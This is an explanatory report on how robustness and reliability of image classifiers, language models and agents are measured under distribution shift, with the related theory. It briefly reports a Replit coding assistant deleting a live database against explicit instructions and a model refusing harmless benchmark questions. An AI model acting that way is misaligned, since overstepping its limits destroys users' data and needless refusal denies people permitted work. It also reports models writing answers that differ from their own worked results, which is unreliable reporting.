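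The argument holds only if Δ is unrelated to the classifiers. If an opponent picks Δ after seeing them, the second term can be large and the linear trend disappears. The same could happen without an opponent when a shift changes a shortcut that only some of the models rely on. The noise result has a different explanation in this model. Noise that is equally strong in every direction changes both the shape and the size of the clouds, but the formula allows only for a change in size. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

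The slope and height of the line differ from shift to shift, so someone has to label data from the new hospital and run several models on them before the line can be fitted. Until then, people who expect accuracy on the line have a reason to prefer the model with the best ID score, but they can't tell whether that model will be right 90% or 60% of the time at the new hospital.

For recent models, it is often unclear what the horizontal axis should be. A model trained on a large part of the web may already have trained on images of foggy streets or from wildlife cameras, so a test that was OOD for AlexNet may not be OOD for it. Miller and colleagues used "ID" for the data of the specific task, even for models pretrained on other data. They also tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 categories without further training. Nothing in these models' training favoured the original CIFAR-10 test set over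 the re-collected one, yet they still lost some accuracy on the new images, though less than usual. The usual drop seems to come partly from training on one version of the data and partly from the new images being harder for the models of the time.

### When a better score goes with a worse result

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which the line slopes downwards, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. They used satellite images in which the region of the world gave a partial clue to the correct label, and replaced many of the training labels with wrong ones. Among models that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, ID and OOD accuracy were negatively correlated. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when models trained on the noisy labels did not fit them all.

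A mislabelled photograph contradicts the real pattern, so a model can fit it only by memorising incidental details. This gives weight to many nuisance features, which have no bearing on the answer. Their effects may be small on in-distribution data, but a distribution shift can change many of these features at once.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier uses m nuisance features, each with a weight between τ and M in size, and that the shift moves these features by random amounts with spread σ. On average, weighted by how much the classifier relies on each feature, the movement is γ in the direction that lowers the classifier's score. Let C be the highest score that any example receives before the shift. If C is no more than mτγ, an example that the classifier had correctly scored as positive is misclassified after the shift with probability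 at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 10, a classifier that uses 40 nuisance features misclassifies at least 71% of such examples, and one that uses 100 misclassifies more than 99.9%. In the paper's simulations, adding noisy training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because the classifier had more wrong labels to memorise.

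The satellite experiment used a label-noise probability of 0.5, far more than a careful developer would accept, and ordinary precautions such as stopping training early restored the positive trend. The experiment proves that the trend can reverse, but it is weak evidence that this happens often.

Another objection, made in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), is that most benchmarks do not include a shift that makes spurious features harmful. If models pick up spurious features, improving their fit to the training data should sometimes make them less accurate on other data, but on most benchmarks it makes them more accurate, a pattern called accuracy on the line. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and shows that the pattern disappears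 when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets audited in the paper still showed this pattern.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, the standard treatment. A model can score well on these images by detecting the tube. If the model is then tested at a second hospital that also X-rays most of its patients after treatment, it will score well there too, and the test will not expose the problem. The model will still fail on untreated patients, who are the ones needing a diagnosis.

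Calling such benchmarks misspecified is fair if their purpose is to detect shortcuts. But a hospital that wants to know how a model will perform with next year's scanner may face a shift under which the shortcuts keep working, and a benchmark with a clean line could then be more realistic. The recommendation to prefer benchmarks without the line makes sense for researchers who study spurious features, but it would be a poor general rule because it selects for one kind of shift.

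The line can also result from averaging. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all the test images, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for a subset with the lowest possible correlation and found one of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

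Higher ID accuracy can go with lower OOD accuracy on three quarters of the OOD data and still go with higher OOD accuracy overall. Suppose one model has an OOD accuracy of 80% on the larger subset and 50% on the remaining quarter, while a second model with better ID accuracy has 78% and 80%. The second model is less accurate on the larger subset, but its overall OOD accuracy is 78.5%, compared with 72.5% for the first.

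A search through so many images could turn up a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models that had played no part in the search. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed hardly any trend, so difficulty alone did not explain the reversal. The affected images also had a medical feature in common, since models that improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The size of such subsets varied widely. In PACS, which tests whether models can recognise objects in sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal was 6% of the images.

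### Shifts that come on gradually

Most of these tests compare two conditions, but snow can be a light dusting or a blizzard. ImageNet-C has graded severities, though its corruptions are fairly crude. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator to produce more realistic changes that can be turned up by degrees. The benchmark has 14 shifts, six of them weather conditions such as fog and sandstorms and eight of them styles such as cartoon or tattoo, and about 192,000 images. For each starting image X, Dünkel and colleagues record the failure point, the lowest severity at which a classifier f no longer gives the correct category c:

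s = min{S : f(X(S)) ≠ c}

The ranking of more than 40 classifiers changed with both the type of shift and its severity. As images were altered to look more like paintings, a standard vision transformer went from doing better than its rivals at low severity to doing worse at high severity. The best classifier in a test at one severity might therefore not be the best at another.

Failures also accumulated more slowly under snow than in the cartoon style, where many models failed abruptly at about the same severity. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that this may be because "comic book" is itself an ImageNet category. If so, some of these errors are debatable, since a comic-book drawing of a dog arguably fits both labels.

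Using artificial images introduces uncertainty because a generator that adds heavy snow may also change the object or the background. Automatic filters removed most images that no longer showed the right object, but about 1% of the remaining images still did not show it. A classifier also did better on the generated images than on real photographs of bad weather. Dünkel and colleagues attribute this to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality, but a system that uses an outdoor camera has to handle those differences too.

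### Estimating accuracy without labels

Every measure described so far needs correct answers for the new data, which users often lack. A clinic may have thousands of unlabelled photographs and no specialist with time to grade them. Researchers have proposed several methods for estimating a model's accuracy from its outputs alone.

One way to estimate accuracy on new data without labelling it uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The developer uses labelled in-distribution (ID) data to choose a threshold so that the share of answers with confidence above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is 90% accurate and 90% of its answers have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 76% of its answers at the new clinic exceed 0.7, its estimated accuracy there is 76%. Another method runs many models on the same images and measures how often they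 agree, which also requires no labels. When the models' accuracies on ID and new data follow a line ("accuracy on the line"), their agreement often follows a similar one, so the developer can use agreement on the new images to estimate accuracy.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they used rank correlation to measure how closely a method's ranking of the models matched their ranking by true accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation, and −1 the reverse order. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

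| Shifted test | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Wildlife cameras in WILDS | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, ill female patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did well on artificial damage, the kind of shift researchers had mostly tested them on before. But on Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues had found no linear trend, the models ranked highest by agreement tended to be the least accurate.

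Spurious features seem to cause much of the trouble. In a collection of celebrity portraits, blond hair is much more common among the women than the men. Models trained on it tend to label blond men as not blond with high confidence, so a method based on confidence counts these errors as correct. When Yu and colleagues split a dataset into groups without such a strong association, the estimates remained accurate.

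Even a high rank correlation shows only which model in a group is best, not whether it is good enough for the clinic. No estimate based only on inputs and outputs can detect a pure concept shift, such as a new threshold for referral, because the photographs and the model's answers stay the same. Labels from a small random sample would reveal it. If a specialist grades 200 randomly chosen photographs from the new clinic by the current standard and the model is right on 84% of them, its true accuracy there is probably within about five points of that.

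## Measuring robustness in language models and AI agents

The tests described so far start from a known training set, such as ImageNet or tissue slides from several hospitals, and then change something. A language model, the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained to predict text. People outside the company that built it rarely know what text it learned from, so they cannot say with confidence what would be new to it.

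### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to apply

Developers train these models on much of the public internet, then on worked exercises, conversations and human feedback, but disclose little about any of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly assessment of how open developers are, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was one of the subjects they disclosed least about. The 2025 edition added companies and changed some indicators, so the drop may overstate the decline in any one company's openness.

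Full disclosure of the training data would not settle the matter. *Contextures* (2025) argues that a test item unlike anything in such a large collection is very improbable, and that researchers need only study changes in the proportions of familiar material. This claim is too strong for material created after developers collected the text, but it raises a reasonable concern about older tests. CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, at first seemed to handle out-of-distribution pictures far better than classifiers trained on ImageNet. Much of this apparent robustness came from training on similar pictures. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which CLIP's performance fell to about the level of ImageNet models when researchers restricted its training images to natural photographs.

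A new task may also recombine familiar parts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses letter-string puzzles to separate degrees of novelty. One operation replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another moves the first letter to the end, so NCCY becomes CCYN. If a model has practised both operations, a new puzzle that combines them is compositional. A puzzle is partly OOD if the model has practised only some of its operations, and wholly OOD if it has practised none. Nobody can classify a request for a sonnet about tax law this way, because there is no list of the operations it requires or of those the model has practised.

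Researchers can test a model on conditions that are new to it by training a small model themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained one from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typing errors, then put errors into a chosen share of the words. Evaluators of commercial models fall back on writing questions after the training data were collected, altering existing questions, or asking the same question many times.

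### Test questions in the training data

The most basic threat to a test is contamination, the presence of test items in the training data. A developer who copies the web for training data may copy the files of a public benchmark too. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists less direct routes, such as blog posts that explain the solutions and training exercises modelled on the test, and notes that some practitioners include test items on purpose. Searching the training data for exact copies does not catch paraphrases or translations.

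*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) contains unusually direct evidence. The researchers gave four base models (models without the further training that makes a chatbot) a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers, none of which were in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with the reference solutions. One reproduction included the original's misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

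To see how much this mattered, the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The adjusted score can understate a model's ability, because the model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. But the researchers counted only complete matches, so they will have missed any leaked item that a model memorised imperfectly.

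### Newer questions and altered questions

A model cannot have memorised answers to questions written after its training data were collected. LiveCodeBench, for instance, takes problems from programming contests and records each contest's date, so an evaluator can compare a model's accuracy on problems from before and after its training cutoff.

But newer questions may simply be harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) deals with this by adding control models whose cutoffs fall after all the problems. Suppose the model under test drops from 60% on older problems to 45% on newer ones, while the controls drop from 62% to 55%. The excess drop is

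(60 − 45) − (62 − 55) = 8 points

and those 8 points are the sign of contamination. The calculation assumes that, without contamination, both groups would have found the change in difficulty equally hard. This assumption failed for GPT-5 and its controls.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles that people posted online, shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret. All nine models scored 6 to 24 points lower on the newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier. Contamination cannot explain the smallest drop (Claude Opus 5.5) or the largest (Grok 4.7), because both models have stated cutoffs late enough to include the newest puzzles. Some of the other models' drops may also come from the newest puzzles being harder.

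Evaluators can also test robustness without relying on dates, by changing the names and numbers in a word problem or rephrasing a request, then checking whether the model still succeeds. In the four-part definition of robustness, the change is the modifier and accuracy is the target. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also covers 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had been slightly changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops could occur because the models had memorised the original tasks or because the changes made the tasks harder. It is difficult to separate these explanations unless people, or models that haven't seen the originals, attempt both versions.

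### Whether one unfamiliar test predicts another

If a model does well on one unfamiliar test, an evaluator would like to infer that it will do well on others. Boglioni and five colleagues tested this inference in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using two families of openly available language models, OPT and OLMo2. The models performed natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A woman is playing the violin" implies "A woman is making music" but not "A woman is on a stage".

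They used eight datasets of such pairs. They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI, then tested it on that dataset and the other seven. Some of the seven are ordinary collections, such as sentences from science exams. Others are designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts. PAWS, for example, contains pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, so a model that only counts shared words will do badly.

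OPT 30B, the largest OPT model in the study, scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS after training on SNLI, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 50%. Depending on which of the two tests they used, a researcher could have concluded that the model was robust or that it had learned nothing useful. The ranking of models also depended on the test. OLMo2 32B scored higher than OPT 30B on PAWS (69.6% to 49.7%) but lower on the science sentences (60.7% to 76.8%).

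Scores on two tests can rise together just because a model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers calculated a version of effective robustness (OOD accuracy minus the accuracy predicted from ID accuracy) for each OOD test at many points during training. They based the predictions on successive stages of training instead of a large set of different models. The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation between their effective robustness values. If it is positive, a model that does better than expected on one test tends to do so on the other.

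The same two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the correlations consistently stronger. Relying on one well-chosen OOD test is therefore a poor strategy, at least for this task.

The study covers only one task and, because computing power was limited, no models much larger than 30 billion parameters. Its models are also far weaker than those of late 2026. The researchers checked whether the models had seen the test sets during their original training, but most of the results were inconclusive. The study is good evidence that OOD tests can disagree, but much weaker evidence of how often they disagree for today's leading models.

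### Repeated trials and the arithmetic of reliability

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Evaluators summarise repeated tries with two measures, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines for a given task: pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k suits a mathematician who can check ten attempted proofs and keep a valid one, while pass^k is more useful to a company whose program issues refunds without supervision.

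If every try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that succeeds on 97% of tries will succeed on five in a row with probability 0.97⁵, or 86%. The same formula applies to a task whose steps must all go right. At 99% per step, a hundred-step task succeeds only 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
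|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent makes a tenth as many errors per step, it can complete a task about ten times as long with the same overall reliability. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes a large difference on long tasks, even though the gain may look trivial on a benchmark.

Real errors are seldom independent. Suppose a model always succeeds on 97 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other three. Its accuracy per try is again 97%, but it succeeds five times in a row on 97% of tasks, not the 86% expected if errors were independent. In general, when the success rate p varies between tasks, the average of p^k is at least as large as the kth power of the average p, so errors that cluster on particular tasks make consistent success more common than the simple formula predicts.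 They also make retrying less useful, since in this example the model would fail the three hard tasks however many times it tried.

In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, agents' successes and failures partly clustered by problem. When the two leading agents had solved a problem on the first run, a further run succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 30% when they had failed. The two figures would have been about the same if the runs had been independent and the problems equally hard.

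### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models repeatedly on questions that ought to be easy. A typical question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools.

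The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. For the same five models, this averaged 85.8%. The table compares four models' results with those expected if every answer were equally likely to be correct, at the model's average accuracy, and errors were independent.

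| Model | One try | 16 out of 16 | 16 out of 16 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try but 29 points behind when it has to be right every time. About 4 of those points come from Opus sometimes refusing to answer harmless questions.

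The errors cluster on individual questions much more than on families. The five best models answered a question correctly on all four tries in 95.5% of cases on average, compared with 88% if tries had been independent. If failures on the four questions in a family were independent of each other, the models would get every try right in 83% of families (95.5% to the fourth power), which is close to the measured 85.8%. So a model that repeatedly fails one question will often answer its near-copies correctly, and the failure reflects the details of that question more than a missing skill. Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together got only 11 wrong answers. Asking a second model to check the first would have helped little there.

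Errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects, made up 73% of all wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include an image. An AI model classified the wrong answers by cause, and a second model put the share at 72%. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its 16-out-of-16 score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

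Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so these figures don't measure error rates in everyday use. "Easy for people" also needs qualification. Four people tried each original question, and it stayed in the benchmark if at least three solved it. On the remaining questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try accuracy. Nobody asked people to answer all four variants four times each, so there are no human consistency scores to compare with the models'.

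### Agents over repeated runs and in changed environments

An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by clicking through a website or editing files. Its success can vary more than a chatbot's, because a small early difference may change its later actions.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. They ran each task three times under identical conditions, then replaced two of the three runs with runs in environments that had cosmetic differences that did not affect the task. The last row of the table comes from *cua-speedrun* (2026), which ran a newer model five times on 50 OSWorld tasks.

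| Agent | Average single run | Every run | Every run if independent | Every run, with cosmetic changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% | 41.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% | 35.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (five runs) | 87.2% | 84% | 50% | not tested |

The cosmetic changes lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by a further 5.5 points. GPT-5's drop was too small to distinguish from chance, and Kimi was already so inconsistent that the changes made no difference. Over ten runs, GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% in all ten.

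GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent, solving 42 of its 50 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. The smaller set of tasks and different set-up rule out an exact comparison, but the result suggests that inconsistency on this kind of task can shrink quickly as models improve.

In other evaluations, agents' results still often vary between attempts at the same task. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, found that Gemini's result changed between attempts on 33 of 85 tasks and Astra's on 8. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), results varied on 18% to 46% of tasks, depending on the model. One agent solved 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but solved only 12 of them in all five.

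Removing the randomness from a model's choice of words does not make agents fully consistent. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did so, two smaller agents became more consistent and a third became less consistent, and all three still failed tasks that they had solved on another run. Rewriting the instructions to state exactly what would count as success raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three runs from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from vague requests that a model can reasonably interpret in two ways.

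A broader study, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models ran every task five times on two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for airline customer service. For each task, consistency is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. As with robustness, a hopeless agent can score perfectly, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

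Consistency was low throughout. Over two years of new models, overall reliability had improved only a little, while accuracy had risen much faster. Most agents handled it well when software tools failed at random or returned data in a different format, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. This fits the reinforcement learning results, where robustness to one kind of change did not imply robustness to another. The customer service results cover only 26 tasks, though, because earlier research had found errors in 24 of the original 50.

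All these measurements need more runs than evaluators usually do. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, for a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. The number of runs needed quadruples when the difference is halved, as is usual with sampling error.

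### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The figure of 37% for a hundred steps at 99% assumes that every mistake is fatal. People who work carefully also make mistakes in long jobs, but they notice and fix most of them. If an agent errs on a share ε of its steps and repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, a task of n steps succeeds with probability

(1 − ε(1 − r))^n

With an error rate of ε = 1% per step and a task of n = 100 steps, repairing half of the errors raises the probability of success from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. An agent that checks its work well can therefore finish long tasks despite a mediocre error rate. However, the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and an agent that misunderstood the task at the start may check every later step against the same misunderstanding.

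Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested whether agents can repair their mistakes by letting them retry a failed task up to five times. When the agents learned only that they had failed, the share of tasks Kimi completed in all three runs rose from 35.7% to 49.6%. When a simulated user also explained what was wrong, it rose to 63.4%. But in both cases the failure signal came from the benchmark's scoring program, which an agent working in an office does not have. The experiment shows that agents can often repair mistakes once they are told that they have failed, but it does not measure how often they would notice by themselves.

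Other evidence on whether models notice their own mistakes is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models were better than older ones at rating their successes above their failures on the customer service tasks, but not noticeably better on the general assistant tasks. Kelly and colleagues found 132 wrong answers in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

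Repair also requires that the mistake can be undone. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against explicit instructions. Noticing such an error afterwards does not restore the data, so the relevant measure for irreversible steps is the probability of getting them right the first time.

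## Why no method can be robust to every change

The results so far concern particular models and changes. Several theorems show more generally that no training method can make models robust to every change. All of these theorems start from the fact that training data do not determine the correct answers for inputs they do not contain.

### No free lunch in miniature

Suppose a clinic records only three yes-or-no facts about each retinal photograph: whether it is dark, whether it shows a spot, and whether the patient is over sixty. There are 2³ = 8 possible inputs. The training data give the correct label for five of them, 1 for "refer" or 0 for "do not refer". The other three inputs could have any labels, so 2³ = 8 labellings fit the data equally well.

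A learner is a training method, treated as a rule that turns any set of examples into a model. After training on the five examples, learner A labels all three unseen inputs as 1, and learner B labels them as 0, 1 and 0.

| True labels of the unseen inputs | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
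| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total, out of 24 | 12 | 12 |

Both learners are wrong half the time on average, and so is every other learner. Each unseen input is labelled 1 in four of the eight labellings and 0 in the other four, so either prediction is wrong in exactly four.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that if every possible labelling counts equally, all learners have the same average error on inputs outside the training set. This general result is known as the no-free-lunch theorem. In cross-validation, a standard procedure, developers repeatedly hold back part of the training data and choose the method that does best on that part. Even choosing the method that does worst, called "anti-cross-validation", is just as good on Wolpert's average.

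The theorem applies only to accuracy on unseen inputs. If the eight inputs are equally common and a learner memorises the five it has seen, it is right on 81% of all inputs on average. Memorising helps little with photographs, because almost every input in use is new.

Held-out tests remain valid despite the theorem. If labels were random, a model would score about 50% on new test photographs, and its developers would see that it had failed to learn. But before an unforeseen shift, nobody has labelled examples from the shifted distribution to test on.

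### What the average assumes

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, argue that counting every labelling equally, though it may look neutral, amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. It treats the label of each unseen input as a separate coin toss, so no number of examples could make one label more likely than the other. It is therefore not very informative that all learners are equally good under this assumption.

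Wolpert had anticipated this complaint. He agreed that some methods do better in the real world, but held that anyone who relies on this has to justify their view of which labellings are likely. He also argued that, for any two methods, as many weightings of the labellings favour one as favour the other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument makes the same assumption again, because it counts all weightings equally. In their view, anyone who proposes a uniform average has to justify it.

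They do accept a weaker statement, which needs no average, that every learner using only data does badly in some situation where another learner does well. A textbook version is easy to prove. Suppose all inputs are equally common and the training set covers at most half of them. Averaged over all labellings, a learner is wrong on half of the unseen inputs, so its average error over all inputs is at least 25%. Its error must be at least that high on some labelling, and a learner that always outputs that labelling would make no errors on it.

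This version is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on how common the bad situations are. For the same reason, it does not show whether anyone will ever encounter one.

### When the inputs change as well

The no-free-lunch theorem leaves open whether a few reasonable assumptions about the deployment distribution would be enough. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined three such assumptions in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. The learner in their setting receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the deployment distribution, such as ungraded photographs from the new clinic.

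One assumption is covariate shift: each input has the same correct label in both places. The other two refer to a class H of models, for example all rules that compare a measurement with a threshold. The **divergence** measures how differently the inputs are distributed, as far as models in H can detect:

div = 2 × max |P_train(A) − P_dep(A)|

Here P_train and P_dep are the training and deployment distributions of inputs, and A ranges over the sets of inputs on which two models in H disagree. The **joint error** λ is the lowest total error that any one model in H achieves in the two places:

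λ = min [err_train(h) + err_dep(h)], over all models h in H

A large λ means that no model in H works well in both.

In an example with twelve positions on a line, the training distribution covers only the odd positions, all labelled 0, and the deployment distribution covers only the even ones, all labelled 1.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
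| Training (T) or deployment (D) | D | T | D | T | D | T | D | T | D | T | D | T |
| Correct label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Let H contain the rules that assign 1 to everything below some threshold and 0 to everything else. Two such rules disagree on the interval between their thresholds. Because the two kinds of point alternate, an interval can contain at most one more point of one kind than of the other. Each point has probability 1/6, so the divergence is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3.

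We can find λ by moving the threshold up from 0. At 0, it labels every point 0, which is right for all the training points and wrong for all the deployment points, so the total error is 1. Moving the threshold just past position 0 corrects one deployment point and lowers the total to 5/6. Moving it past position 1 adds a training error and raises the total back to 1. The total continues to alternate between 5/6 and 1, so its minimum, λ, is 5/6.

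With N points of each kind, the divergence is 2/N and λ is 1 − 1/N. (The paper's values differ by constant factors, which does not affect the argument.) For N = 1,000, the divergence is 0.002 and λ is 0.999. Threshold rules can then barely distinguish the two sets of inputs, and covariate shift holds, yet a threshold rule that fits the training data perfectly is wrong on at least 99.9% of deployment inputs.

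### Why a cleverer learner does not help

Threshold rules are crude, and one might hope that a better learner would notice the pattern. The proof rules this out for all learners.

1. Keep the training points as they are, and consider two possible labellings of the even positions: all ones and all zeros. Covariate shift holds under both, because no position occurs in both distributions.
2. The learner receives odd positions labelled 0 and even positions without labels. These data are the same under both labellings, so the learner produces the same model f.
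3. At each even position f outputs either 0 or 1, which is wrong under exactly one of the two labellings. Its two deployment errors therefore add up to 1. If f labels four of the six even positions 1, for instance, its error is 2/6 under all ones and 4/6 under all zeros.
4. Whatever sample the learner draws, then, f is wrong at least half the time under one of the labellings. For at least one labelling, this happens with probability 1/2 or more.

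More data of the same kind would not help, because it would also be the same under both labellings. A learner that makes random choices does no better on average.

This shows that covariate shift and a small divergence do not guarantee success. Nor do covariate shift and a small λ, as another example shows. A measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in training, and the label is 1 below 0.85, 0 from 0.85 to 0.95, and 1 above that. The deployment inputs all lie above 0.95, between the training inputs there, so their labels could again be all ones or all zeros. If they are all ones, the rule "always 1" has errors of 10% in training and 0% in deployment. If they are all zeros, a rule that predicts 1 below 0.85 and 0 above it has errors of 5% and 0%. So λ is at most 0.1 in either case, but the divergence is 1.9, close to its maximum of 2.

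Among threshold rules, ordinary training selects the one with its threshold at 0.85, because it has the lower training error. This rule labels every deployment input 0. A popular alternative, reweighting, gives more influence to the training examples that most resemble the deployment inputs. Here those examples have the label 1, so the reweighted model labels every deployment input 1. One of these models is correct on every deployment input and the other on none, but identifying the correct one requires deployment labels.

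| Assumptions | Do they guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes, even with ordinary training |

The positive result in the last row rests on a bound of the kind that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved:

err_dep(h) ≤ err_train(h) + div/2 + λ

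To see why the bound holds, let h* be the model that achieves λ. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement differs between the two distributions by at most div/2, and in training they disagree only where one of them is wrong. With a training error of 5%, a divergence of 0.06 and λ = 0.04, the deployment error is at most 12%. In the example with twelve positions, the bound is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, so it guarantees nothing.

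A clinic can estimate the divergence from ungraded photographs. But Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* that estimating λ usually takes some labelled deployment data. In the proof, a small λ would favour all zeros over all ones, so the learner most needs to know whether λ is small, but it cannot check this.

### What overlapping inputs cost

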